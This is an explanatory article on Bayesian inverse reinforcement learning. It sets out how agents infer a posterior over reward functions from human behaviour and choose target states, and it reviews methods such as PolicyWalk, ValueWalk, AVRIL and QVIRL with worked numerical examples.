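# Inferring an Unknown Reward Function: Bayesian Reward Inference and the Choice of Target States

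## The problem: choosing where to go when the reward is unknown

Bayesian reward inference is a family of methods for agents that do not know what they should be trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting step by step, a reward function assigns a number to each situation, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A designer usually writes this function in advance, but the Bayesian approach treats it as unknown. The agent starts with a probability distribution over candidate reward functions, revises it as evidence comes in, and uses the result to decide what to do. Most of the evidence comes from what people do, choose, and write.

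Reward inference exists because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect it to three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should at first be uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Russell had already introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from behaviour, in 1998, and control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s. The Bayesian version dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to looking for a single reward function because there is usually too little information to identify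 one. In their opening example, an expert keeps steering back towards the same few states, and at least three quite different reward functions would explain this behaviour.

A distribution over reward functions is not yet a decision, though. The agent still has to pick somewhere to go.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as an example. The state is what the shop knows about a customer, including the contents of the basket. The action is the product the shop suggests next. The transition probabilities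 give the chance that the customer adds something, keeps browsing or checks out, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. An agent that knows every part of the MDP only has to plan, which it can do with textbook algorithms.

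Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that most Bayesian work on model-based reinforcement learning treats the reward as known and the transition probabilities as unknown. In reward inference, by contrast, the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, or can learn that separately, but does not know the reward. Let R(s; θ) be the reward of state s, where θ stands for the unknown parameters that determine the reward function. If the agent knew θ, it could calculate the reward of any state. Instead, it must choose a target state (the state it decides to reach, or the end state its plan should bring about) while unsure what any of the candidates is worth.

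### From evidence to a posterior

Three distributions do the work. The prior p(θ) describes the agent's belief before it has any evidence. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the evidence D if θ were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the belief after the evidence:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator is the numerator added up over every possible θ, and it makes the posterior sum to one.

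Suppose there are three hypotheses, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and the agent gives each a prior probability of one third. It then receives a noisy report about the reward, which has probability 0.6 if θ₁ is true, 0.3 if θ₂ is true and 0.1 if θ₃ is true. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior gives 0.2, 0.1 and about 0.033. Dividing each by their sum, about 0.333, gives a posterior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The posterior matches the likelihoods here only because the prior is flat and the likelihoods sum to one. Likelihoods of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same posterior, since only their ratios matter.

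The same step applies to further evidence, with the old posterior as the new prior. A second, independent report with the same content would move the three probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Real evidence comes in several kinds. An agent can observe rewards directly by visiting a state and receiving a number, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a demonstration, a person carries out the task, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states the usual assumption that the person acts optimally for an internal reward function. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two courses of behaviour. A written reward function is also evidence, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats it as information about the reward its designer intended, not as the intended reward itself. Instructions such as "Do not go over the water" have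 no reward of their own, so the agent must first work out which behaviour fits the words.

Each kind of evidence needs its own likelihood. For human behaviour, this is a model of how a person with a given reward would act. The kinds also differ in how many hypotheses they can rule out. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for one common class of reward functions, comparisons leave strictly fewer candidates than demonstrations or corrections do. A comparison can involve any two courses of behaviour, whereas a demonstration or a correction gives information only about alternatives with the same starting point.

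### Predicting the reward of a state

The agent needs to predict the reward r that it would receive in some state s, and θ is useful only for making that prediction. The rules of probability give the prediction as the sum of the joint distribution of r and θ over θ.

p(r | s, D) = ∫ p(r, θ | s, D) dθ = ∫ p(r | s, θ, D) p(θ | s, D) dθ

Two assumptions simplify the right-hand side. Once θ is fixed, the old evidence carries no further information about the reward at s, so D drops out of the first factor. Merely considering s is not evidence about θ either, so s drops out of the second. The result is the predictive reward distribution:

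p(r | s, D) = ∫ p(r | s, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The integral averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability. With three hypotheses, it is a sum of three terms. Suppose the agent in the example has three possible target states, A, B and C, with the following rewards.

| Target state | Reward if θ₁ (0.6) | Reward if θ₂ (0.3) | Reward if θ₃ (0.1) | Mean | Standard deviation |
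|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −10 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

The predictive distribution for A assigns probability 0.6 to a reward of 10, 0.3 to a reward of 2 and 0.1 to a reward of −10. Its mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 5.6. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 39.84. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 6.3.

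Predicting A's reward from only the most probable hypothesis gives 10, nearly twice the mean, because it leaves out the one-in-ten chance of a disaster.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies the same integral to process reward models, which score a language model's reasoning one step at a time. The space of hypotheses is continuous and too large to integrate over, so the method replaces the integral with a weighted sum over an ensemble of reward models, each representing one hypothesis.

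### The linear case

The integral has an exact solution when the reward is a weighted sum of state features, R(s; θ) = φ(s)ᵀθ, where φ(s) is the vector of features for state s and θ holds one weight per feature. The features don't have to be designed by hand. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on Atari games, froze all of it except the last layer, and used the inputs to that layer as φ(s).

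Suppose further that the reward the agent actually receives is r = φ(s)ᵀθ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², and that the posterior over θ is a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A weighted sum of Gaussian quantities is again Gaussian, so φ(s)ᵀθ has mean φ(s)ᵀμ and variance φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s). The noise is independent of θ, so its variance simply adds on:

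r | s, D ~ N( φ(s)ᵀμ, φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s) + σ² )

The lecture notes *Bayesian Gaussian / Linear Models* derive this in a few lines for ordinary regression, where r can be any measured quantity, including a reward.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate reward learning with a small grid world in which a robot heads for a goal and may cross a rug on the way. Suppose a similar world has two features, "is the goal" and "is on the rug". In this invented example, the weights have posterior means of 10 for the goal and −2 for the rug, with variances of 1 and 4 and no correlation, and the noise variance is 1. A goal cell on the rug has φ = (1, 1), so its predicted reward is 10 − 2 = 8, with variance 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. A rug cell without the goal has φ = (0, 1), so its predicted reward is −2, with variance 4 + 1 = 5.

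The posterior is exactly Gaussian when the prior is Gaussian and the evidence consists of observed rewards with Gaussian noise. If the prior has mean m₀ and covariance S₀, and the matrix Φ lists the features of the visited states row by row, then

Σ⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ² and μ = Σ(S₀⁻¹m₀ + Φᵀr/σ²),

where r is now the list of rewards received. Demonstrations and comparisons have likelihoods of a different shape, and for them the Gaussian is at best an approximation. Bajgar and colleagues note that, outside a few special cases, nobody can calculate the posterior over rewards analytically at all.

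### Parameter uncertainty and noise

The first term in the variance, φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s), is parameter uncertainty, which comes from the agent not knowing the weights θ. The second, σ², is chance variation in the reward itself, and it would remain even if the agent knew θ perfectly. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) makes this distinction with a biased coin. Repeated flips make the estimate of the probability of heads more precise, but they don't make the next flip any less random.

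In the grid world, one visit to an ordinary rug cell cuts the variance of the rug weight from 4 to 1/(1/4 + 1) = 0.8, and ten visits cut it to about 0.1. The noise variance stays at 1 throughout. Bishop shows in a standard textbook that, for regression, the variance due to uncertainty about the parameters goes to zero as data accumulate, leaving only the noise.

The same split applies without Gaussians. Parameter uncertainty is then the spread of the expected rewards across hypotheses, and *EUBRL* (2025), a Bayesian reinforcement learning method, defines it as the degree of disagreement within the agent's belief. In the three-state example, all of the spread is parameter uncertainty, because each hypothesis fixes the reward of A exactly. That reward differs by up to 20 points between hypotheses.

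If an agent returns to a state n times and learns nothing in between, its average reward per visit has variance φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s) + σ²/n. More visits shrink the second term, which comes from randomness in the reward, but not the first, because an error in the agent's estimate of the reward function is the same on every visit. Some evidence also bears on only one of these terms. Bajgar and colleagues allow the true reward to be random, but they model an expert who decides by expected reward, so the expert's choices are informative about that expectation but not about how much the reward varies around it.

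The right kind of evidence can reduce parameter uncertainty, but an agent that only collects more of the kind it already has may stay as uncertain as before. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the common textbook definition of parameter uncertainty, as the part that more data will remove, is wrong as it stands. In its construction, a hidden coin flip determines the outcome in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the outcomes have nothing to do with the flip. No amount of such data reduces the uncertainty, yet a single observation from the first region removes it. The grid world behaves in much the same way. A million visits to ordinary rug cells would settle the rug weight but leave the variance of the goal weight at its initial value of 1. A single visit to the goal would then halve that variance.

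The uncertainty of an ensemble is usually measured by how much its members disagree. Young also shows that under one form of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change, and that under another it reflects little more than the networks' random initialization.

Variance is only one way to measure uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the terms "aleatoric" (for noise) and "epistemic" (for parameter uncertainty) have come to cover too many different quantities, and that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision at hand and its losses. This approach gives variance when the task is to guess a number and the penalty is the squared error, but here the agent's task is to choose a target. The standard deviations in the table are therefore a convenient summary of uncertainty,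 but they don't measure how much the agent stands to lose.

### Why a list of states is not enough

An agent could compute a predictive distribution for every state, store the results in a list and plan from that. For some purposes this works. The expected total reward of a fixed path is the sum of the expected rewards along it, whatever the connections between them. The spread of the total is another matter, because the rewards of different states depend on the same θ and so tend to be wrong together. In the linear case the covariance between the expected rewards of two states s and s′ is

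Cov( R(s; θ), R(s′; θ) | D ) = φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s′)

The covariance between the rewards of the rug cell and the goal cell is 4. Ignoring noise, their separate variances are 4 and 5. An agent that used only these variances would add them and get 9 for a path that crosses the rug cell to reach the goal cell. The variance of the path's total reward is actually 4 + 5 + 2 × 4 = 17, because if the person minds the rug more than the agent thinks, both steps turn out worse than predicted.

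Correlation can also reduce the uncertainty in a plan's total reward. In the three-state example, A's reward tends to be lower under the hypotheses where C's is higher, and their covariance is −12.96. If a plan could visit both states and collect both rewards, the total would have a standard deviation of 6.6, compared with 8.4 if the covariance were ignored.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that make the same prediction for each toss of a coin but different predictions for a sequence of tosses. The first is sure that the coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads on each toss. The second thinks that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, so no test of single predictions could distinguish them. But the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability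 of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it a probability of 1/3.

Their other example is closer to choosing a target. A service must recommend two films out of four to a viewer of unknown type, and wants the viewer to enjoy at least one. Two of the films are safe, each with a 62 per cent chance of success. Of the other two, one type of viewer is almost sure to love the first and dislike the second, and the other type the reverse, so each film has only a 50 per cent chance. Picking the best films one at a time selects the two safe ones, which leaves a chance of more than 10 per cent that the viewer likes neither, while the other pair is nearly certain to include one the viewer enjoys.

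Even a choice between two single states can depend on the correlation between their values. Some evidence reveals only differences in value, not absolute levels. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the likelihood they use for demonstrations does not change if the long-run value of every action goes up by the same constant, and they model the covariances explicitly for this reason. An agent might learn that s′ is worth exactly one point more than s but have little idea what either is worth. A list of each state's separate distribution would then show two wide, overlapping distributions, making the choice look close even though s′ is certain to be better.

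Correlation also lets an agent generalise. *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a prior under which images that look similar are likely to have similar rewards, so the robot can score views that no demonstrator recorded. Ramachandran and Amir built a comparable prior for adventure games, reasoning that neighbouring states usually have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked.

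The simplest way to keep the correlations is to draw samples of θ from the posterior. Each sample is a complete reward function, so the agent can add up the reward of a whole path under each one and see how the totals vary. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop, and used such samples to put high-confidence bounds on a policy's performance at an Atari game.

### One posterior, several targets

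Even with the predictive distributions, the agent in the three-state example has no obvious choice of where to go. A has the highest mean reward, but only by 0.6, and it is the only state where the reward could be negative. B is worth 5 under every hypothesis. C has the lowest mean but would be by far the best choice if θ₂ were true. Each state is best under some hypothesis: A under θ₁, C under θ₂ and B under θ₃.

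The ranking is also not very stable. Before the noisy report arrived, the means were 0.67 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so an agent that chooses the state with the highest mean would have gone to B. After a single unreliable report, it goes to A instead.

Reasonable rules lead the agent to different choices. Maximising the average selects A, and a sufficiently cautious rule selects B. Burke and colleagues note that their robot could use the same uncertainty estimate either to keep to regions where it is sure of the reward or to seek out promising ones where it is not. If the agent can get another report before it moves, waiting may be better than committing to any of the three. If a person already knows which hypothesis is true, there is a case for letting that person choose.

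## How a posterior over rewards is inferred from behaviour

In the three-state example, the agent received a report and already knew how probable that report was under each hypothesis. When it observes a person's actions instead, it has to work out how probable those actions would be under each candidate reward function.

### One reward function or many

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) describes an observer who has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. In an MDP, the observer infers the reward from the policy and the transition probabilities.

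Andrew Ng and Russell turned the problem into algorithms in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the policy takes action a₁ in every state, which relabelling the actions can make true of any policy. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ the matrix for some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a, all entries of

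(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

are zero or more. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference between the expected value of the next state after a₁ and after a. The condition therefore rules out any single deviation that would lead somewhere better.

Many reward functions pass this test. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The observed action should beat the next-best one by as much as possible, and the rewards should have a small total absolute size, which tends to leave most states with zero reward. The search then becomes a linear programme, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. But according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex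 Optimization* (2025), most later formulations are nonconvex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Preferences of this kind produce a single answer, but the behaviour does not favour that answer over the others. In Ramachandran and Amir's opening four-state example, the expert's action in state s₁ leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The expert keeps returning to s₁. It may value s₁ itself, or it may value only s₂ or only s₃ and return to s₁ for the 30 per cent chance of reaching that state next. Each explanation would give a different target to an agent choosing which state to aim for. More data of the same kind may not help, since Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note Russell's observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

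Single estimates have still been useful. Bajgar and colleagues cite route-finding in Google Maps on a global scale and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic, both of which use IRL without a posterior. A reward function can be wrong in many states and still produce good routes, as long as the errors don't change which route is best. But a single estimate doesn't show which states it is wrong about, so an agent that uses it to pick a new target can't tell whether the estimate is wrong there.

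Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) keeps a full posterior distribution over reward functions. The agent infers this distribution from a person's choices, because it never observes rewards as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. Those choices depend on what the person expects to happen afterwards. Someone who leaves a warm room for a cold street may dislike the room or may want something at the far end of the street. To judge how well a candidate reward function explains this choice, the agent must first work out what a good plan would be for someone with that reward function.

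### The likelihood of an action

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward rather than, for example, taking random actions to explore. They also assume that its policy stays the same over time. Given the reward function, each action then depends only on the current state, so the probability of the observed actions is the product of their individual probabilities.

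Let Q*(s, a; R) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The model of the expert is

p(a | s, R) ∝ exp( β Q*(s, a; R) )

where β (α in their paper) sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the expert almost always takes the best one. An expert of this kind is Boltzmann-rational. Real people may not be, but the framework accepts other models in the same place. One alternative makes the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and another has the expert act rationally except for occasional lapses.

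For observations (s₁, a₁) to (sₖ, aₖ), the posterior is

p(R | D) ∝ exp( β Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R) ) p(R)

The first proportionality sign leaves out a divisor that depends on R. This divisor is the sum of exp(β Q*) over the available actions, and it makes their probabilities sum to one. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant and drop it. Later papers keep it, which makes a considerable difference to the posterior.

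Suppose that, after the noisy report, the agent in the three-state example sees a person who knows the true reward walk to B. State B is worth 5 under all three hypotheses, so exp(β × 5) is the same under each, and without the divisor the agent would learn nothing. With the divisor and β = 0.5, the probability of choosing B is 0.08 under θ₁, 0.03 under θ₂ and 0.92 under θ₃, because B is the best option only under θ₃. The posterior moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.31, 0.06, 0.63). The mean reward of A falls from 5.6 to −3.1, so the person's choice of B gives the agent good reason to avoid A, even though the person never went there.

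Dropping the divisor also means that, under a flat prior, the most probable reward function gives every state the maximum reward, whatever the expert did. This happens because raising any state's reward can never lower Q*. The full version, which divides by the sum over actions, does not have this flaw.

The posterior also depends on β. If the agent in the example used β = 0.1, it would treat the person as a much less reliable guide, and the same walk to B would move the posterior only to (0.58, 0.25, 0.17).

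### What the priors assume about goals

When the behaviour fits many reward functions, the agent's beliefs about which is correct depend heavily on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir propose several priors, most of which treat the rewards of different states as independent.

A uniform prior gives equal density to every reward between −Rmax and Rmax, and suits an agent with no expectations about the rewards. Gaussian and Laplacian priors are centred on zero, so they suit problems in which most states have little or no reward. The log of a Laplacian density falls in proportion to the absolute reward, while the log of a Gaussian density falls with its square. Suppose the data fit a reward of 3 in one state as well as they fit a reward of 1 in each of three states. The Laplacian prior gives both cases the same density, because the absolute values add up to 3 in each. The Gaussian prior gives the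 three smaller rewards a higher density, because their squares add up to 3 rather than 9, so it gives less weight to a single strong goal than the Laplacian prior does.

For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, one proposed prior is a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the reward range. Its density at 1 per cent of the maximum reward is about five times its density at half the maximum. But the distribution is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones, and the assumption that goals are rare has to be added separately.

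Ramachandran and Amir state that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the peak of the Bayesian posterior under a Laplacian prior. The logarithm of that prior contributes the same kind of penalty on total absolute reward that Ng and Russell's algorithm uses to choose one answer. On this reading, the penalty is an assumption that most states have little or no reward.

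*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended the result to most of the IRL algorithms that existed by then. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe each algorithm as searching for the posterior's peak, with its own prior and its own way of scoring how well a reward function fits the expert's policy. Choi and Kim recommended the peak as the estimate. Ramachandran and Amir had argued for the mean, because posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks and the highest need not represent the rest. The mean also minimises the expected squared error in the reward, and they prove that planning for the mean reward gives the best expected performance.

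### Sampling with PolicyWalk

The mean is hard to calculate exactly, even with a uniform prior, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it from samples. They draw these with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves through the space of reward functions and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

The PolicyWalk sampler moves on a grid whose points are lists of rewards. It starts at a random point and computes the optimal policy there. At each step it picks a neighbouring point at random, which is a slightly different reward function. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, the sampler moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current point's. For instance, a proposed move from a point with probability 0.6 to one with probability 0.3 is accepted half the time. The calculation uses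 only ratios of posterior probabilities, so there is no need to compute the denominator in Bayes' rule.

Each comparison requires Q* for the new reward function, and computing Q* means solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by storing the current optimal policy. For a fixed policy, the value of each action is a linear function of the rewards, so it takes little computation to update. PolicyWalk then checks whether any action now has a higher value than the one the policy chooses. If none does, the old policy is still optimal and no planning is necessary. Otherwise, a few rounds of planning from the old policy usually find the new one.

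Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior the sampler gets within an error ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states. The proof requires the bound on rewards to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They regard this as harmless, because one can multiply the mean reward back up afterwards without changing the best policy. But it does affect the posterior, because the likelihood depends on β times Q*. Shrinking the rewards while keeping β fixed amounts to assuming a less reliable expert, and increasingly so as N grows. The proof also uses the likelihood without its divisor.

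They tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian. The demonstrations came from two kinds of simulated expert: a learning agent stopped reasonably close to the optimal policy, and an agent that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. For both, the Bayesian method with a uniform prior estimated the true rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. Neither expert was exactly Boltzmann-rational and the prior did not match the true distribution of rewards, so the method tolerated some error in its assumptions. For a 16-state MDP, they also compared their samples with the reward functions that had produced the same expert trajectory, and the two sets looked very similar. However, they compared the method with only one other algorithm and did not test it on human demonstrations.

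### Working backwards from values

PolicyWalk's shortcuts don't remove the main cost. A sampler may need thousands of candidate reward functions, and many of them require more planning. The equation that links rewards and values suggests a way out:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Finding Q* from R means solving this equation for all states at once, usually by repeated sweeps. Finding R from Q* takes a single subtraction. If an action is worth 8, and leads with equal probability to states worth 10 and 2, then with γ = 0.9 its immediate reward must be 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.6.

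*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueWalk, a sampler built around this asymmetry. It proposes a set of Q-values, computes the rewards they imply, and scores the rewards with the prior and the Q-values with the likelihood. A correction term accounts for the change of variables, although leaving it out made little difference in practice. The calculation is also differentiable, so the sampler can use the posterior's gradient to make long jumps to other plausible points, whereas PolicyWalk moves between neighbouring points.

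On a grid of 9 states, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds per effective sample (the equivalent of one independent draw) and ValueWalk took 0.20 seconds. With 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds and ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds. A version of PolicyWalk that, like ValueWalk, used slopes to choose its jumps took 18 seconds. The better jumps therefore made sampling about 13 times faster, and the switch to values made it another 24 times faster.

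The smallest grid also shows what a posterior over rewards looks like. The expert started in one corner, the goal in the next corner was worth 10, and the cell between them was worth −30. Every other cell was worth −1. After 50 demonstration steps, the posterior was close to the true reward in most cells but not at the goal, where some samples had mildly negative rewards. The episode ended at the goal, so the expert could have been heading for something good or just escaping from somewhere bad. The samples with a negative reward at the goal always had negative rewards in other cells too, and separate distributions for each cell would not show this connection.

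ValueWalk can also handle continuous states, by sampling the parameters of a function that outputs Q-values. On three standard control tasks, including a simulated moon landing, it approached the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021. But ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

### Fitting an approximate posterior

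AVRIL is fast because it uses variational inference. This means adjusting the parameters of a convenient type of distribution, such as a Gaussian, to match the posterior as closely as possible, instead of sampling from the posterior. Inference then becomes the kind of optimisation that neural networks do well. AVRIL trains one network to output a mean and variance for the reward of each state and another to output Q-values, with a penalty for violating the equation that links rewards and Q-values.

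This shortcut understates the uncertainty in the rewards, because the second network produces only one estimate of the Q-values and the equation ties rewards to values. On the 9-state grid, the true rewards of both the goal and the dangerous cell were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior, so an agent relying on it would be confident and wrong about the two cells that matter most.

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines the variational approach with ValueWalk's use of values. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for Q*, along with a vector. Pairs with nearby vectors have strongly correlated values. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over all the Q-values, which determines the distribution over rewards.

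QVIRL approximates two steps. First, the link between values and rewards contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses a 1961 method that takes the quantities two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Second, the probability of an action, averaged over uncertain Q-values, has no exact formula, so QVIRL uses a closed-form approximation. The network is then trained to make the demonstrated actions probable, with a penalty for moving the rewards far from the prior.

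To see how much these approximations distort the posterior, the researchers ran QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 64-cell grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference posterior (lower is better) | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| True rewards inside the 90 per cent interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
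| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90 per cent interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| True reward earned by a policy planned on the mean (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The second row is the most useful for an agent that has to choose a target. Intervals meant to contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time do so for QVIRL, but only about half the time for AVRIL. AVRIL's policies also did worse than acting at random, even though the researchers had tuned its main setting on separate grids to bring its posterior as close as possible to the reference.

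QVIRL also learned two Atari games directly from screen pixels, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had demonstrated. With 20 demonstrations it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that keeps no posterior. These scores show that the policies are good, but they are weak evidence about the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates, because nobody can draw reference samples for a problem of that size. The network also learns its posterior only where it has data, and the agent most needs uncertainty estimates in places the expert never went, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding trajectories from other sources.

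### Reusing tasks with known rewards

Another way to avoid planning is to estimate the likelihood from examples. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers cases where the observer already has demonstrations from several training tasks and knows the reward function behind each. In its hospital example, clinicians' notes may record the aim of a treatment along with the treatment itself, and the task is to infer a new clinician's aims from a few cases.

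The method estimates the probability of an action under a candidate reward function from what experts with similar reward functions did in similar states. It uses kernel density estimation, weighting every training example by how close its reward function is to the candidate and how close its state and action are to the observed ones. The estimate doesn't use Q-values, so the sampler doesn't have to plan.

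Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as both sets of demonstrations grow, the posterior concentrates on the true reward function or on others that would produce the same behaviour. The proof requires the training tasks to cover the space of reward functions well enough, which gets harder as the number of reward parameters rises. The theorem gives no rate of concentration. On a grid with 25 separate rewards, the method found the right goal but gave wrong rewards to some other cells. Describing the reward with a few features helped. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, where each state has 46 measurements, a network compressed the measurements and the treatment to three features. The inferred rewards led to smaller losses than AVRIL's when there were fewer than 1,000 demonstration samples.

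The method requires known rewards, which limits where it applies. If people could readily state the reward function behind their past behaviour, there would be less need to infer it.

### Inferring a target state directly

Sometimes the observer can assume that a person is simply trying to get somewhere. The unknown is then the target state itself. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, use a reward function that gives a positive constant C at a goal state g and zero everywhere else. The posterior over goals is

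p(g | D) ∝ p(g) Πᵢ p(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

where p(a | s, g) is the Boltzmann model with Q* computed for goal g. There are only as many hypotheses as there are states, so the observer can solve one planning problem per state in advance and reuse the answers.

The posterior also predicts what the person will do next. In a new state s,

p(a | s, D) = Σ p(a | s, g) p(g | D)

where the sum runs over the possible goals. This has the same form as the predictive reward distribution, with actions in place of rewards.

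In an invented example, someone in a corridor may be going to the kitchen on the left, or to the office or the exit, both on the right. Each step to the right has probability 0.2 if the goal is the kitchen and 0.8 otherwise. After two such steps, a flat prior becomes a posterior of 0.03 for the kitchen and 0.485 for each of the others. The person now reaches a fork, with one branch to the office and one to the exit. If people take the correct direction with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1, the predicted probability is 0.44 for each branch and 0.12 for turning back. Most of that 0.12 is the chance that someone going to the office or the exit turns back by mistake.

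People often have several errands, and a single goal then explains their path badly. In a 2012 model by Michini and How, each observed step can have its own subgoal, and the number of subgoals is inferred from the data. The prior probability that a step joins an existing subgoal is proportional to the number of steps already assigned to it, and the prior probability that it starts a new one is proportional to a fixed parameter. If one subgoal has six steps, another has three and the parameter is 1, the next step has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the first, 0.3 of joining the second and 0.1 of starting a new one.

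Šošić and colleagues show that this model cannot predict well. Its probabilities for the next subgoal depend only on those counts, so they are the same whether the person is at the office door or in the kitchen. In their own model, states a short journey apart are likely to share a subgoal. They also give a variant for people whose aims change along the way, in which steps close in time are likely to share a subgoal.

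They also found that the usual Boltzmann likelihood favours goals in unexpected places. In one test, the demonstration was a straight path up a grid, and the posterior gave high probability to the corners and upper edge as well as to cells further along the same line. An agent that bumps into a wall tends to stay beside it, so it can collect the reward from a goal there repeatedly, and the Q-values for that goal are high whichever first step the agent takes. Discounting caused another distortion by favouring goals near the end of the recorded path, even though the recording might have stopped early. The size of C also matters, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling β.

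They fix this by rescaling the Q-values in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1. The likelihood then no longer depends on C, and β has the same meaning in every state. If β is the natural logarithm of 10, for example, the best action is always ten times as probable as the worst. With this change, most of the spurious probability at the edges disappeared and the posterior extended along the line of travel. The complete model predicted behaviour better than Michini and How's method and other IRL methods on every task they tried, including some where the expert's true reward was spread over many states.

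The agent's target can differ from the person's. If the person in the corridor is going to the exit, a helpful robot might do better to hold the door than to follow them.

### Inverse planning in people

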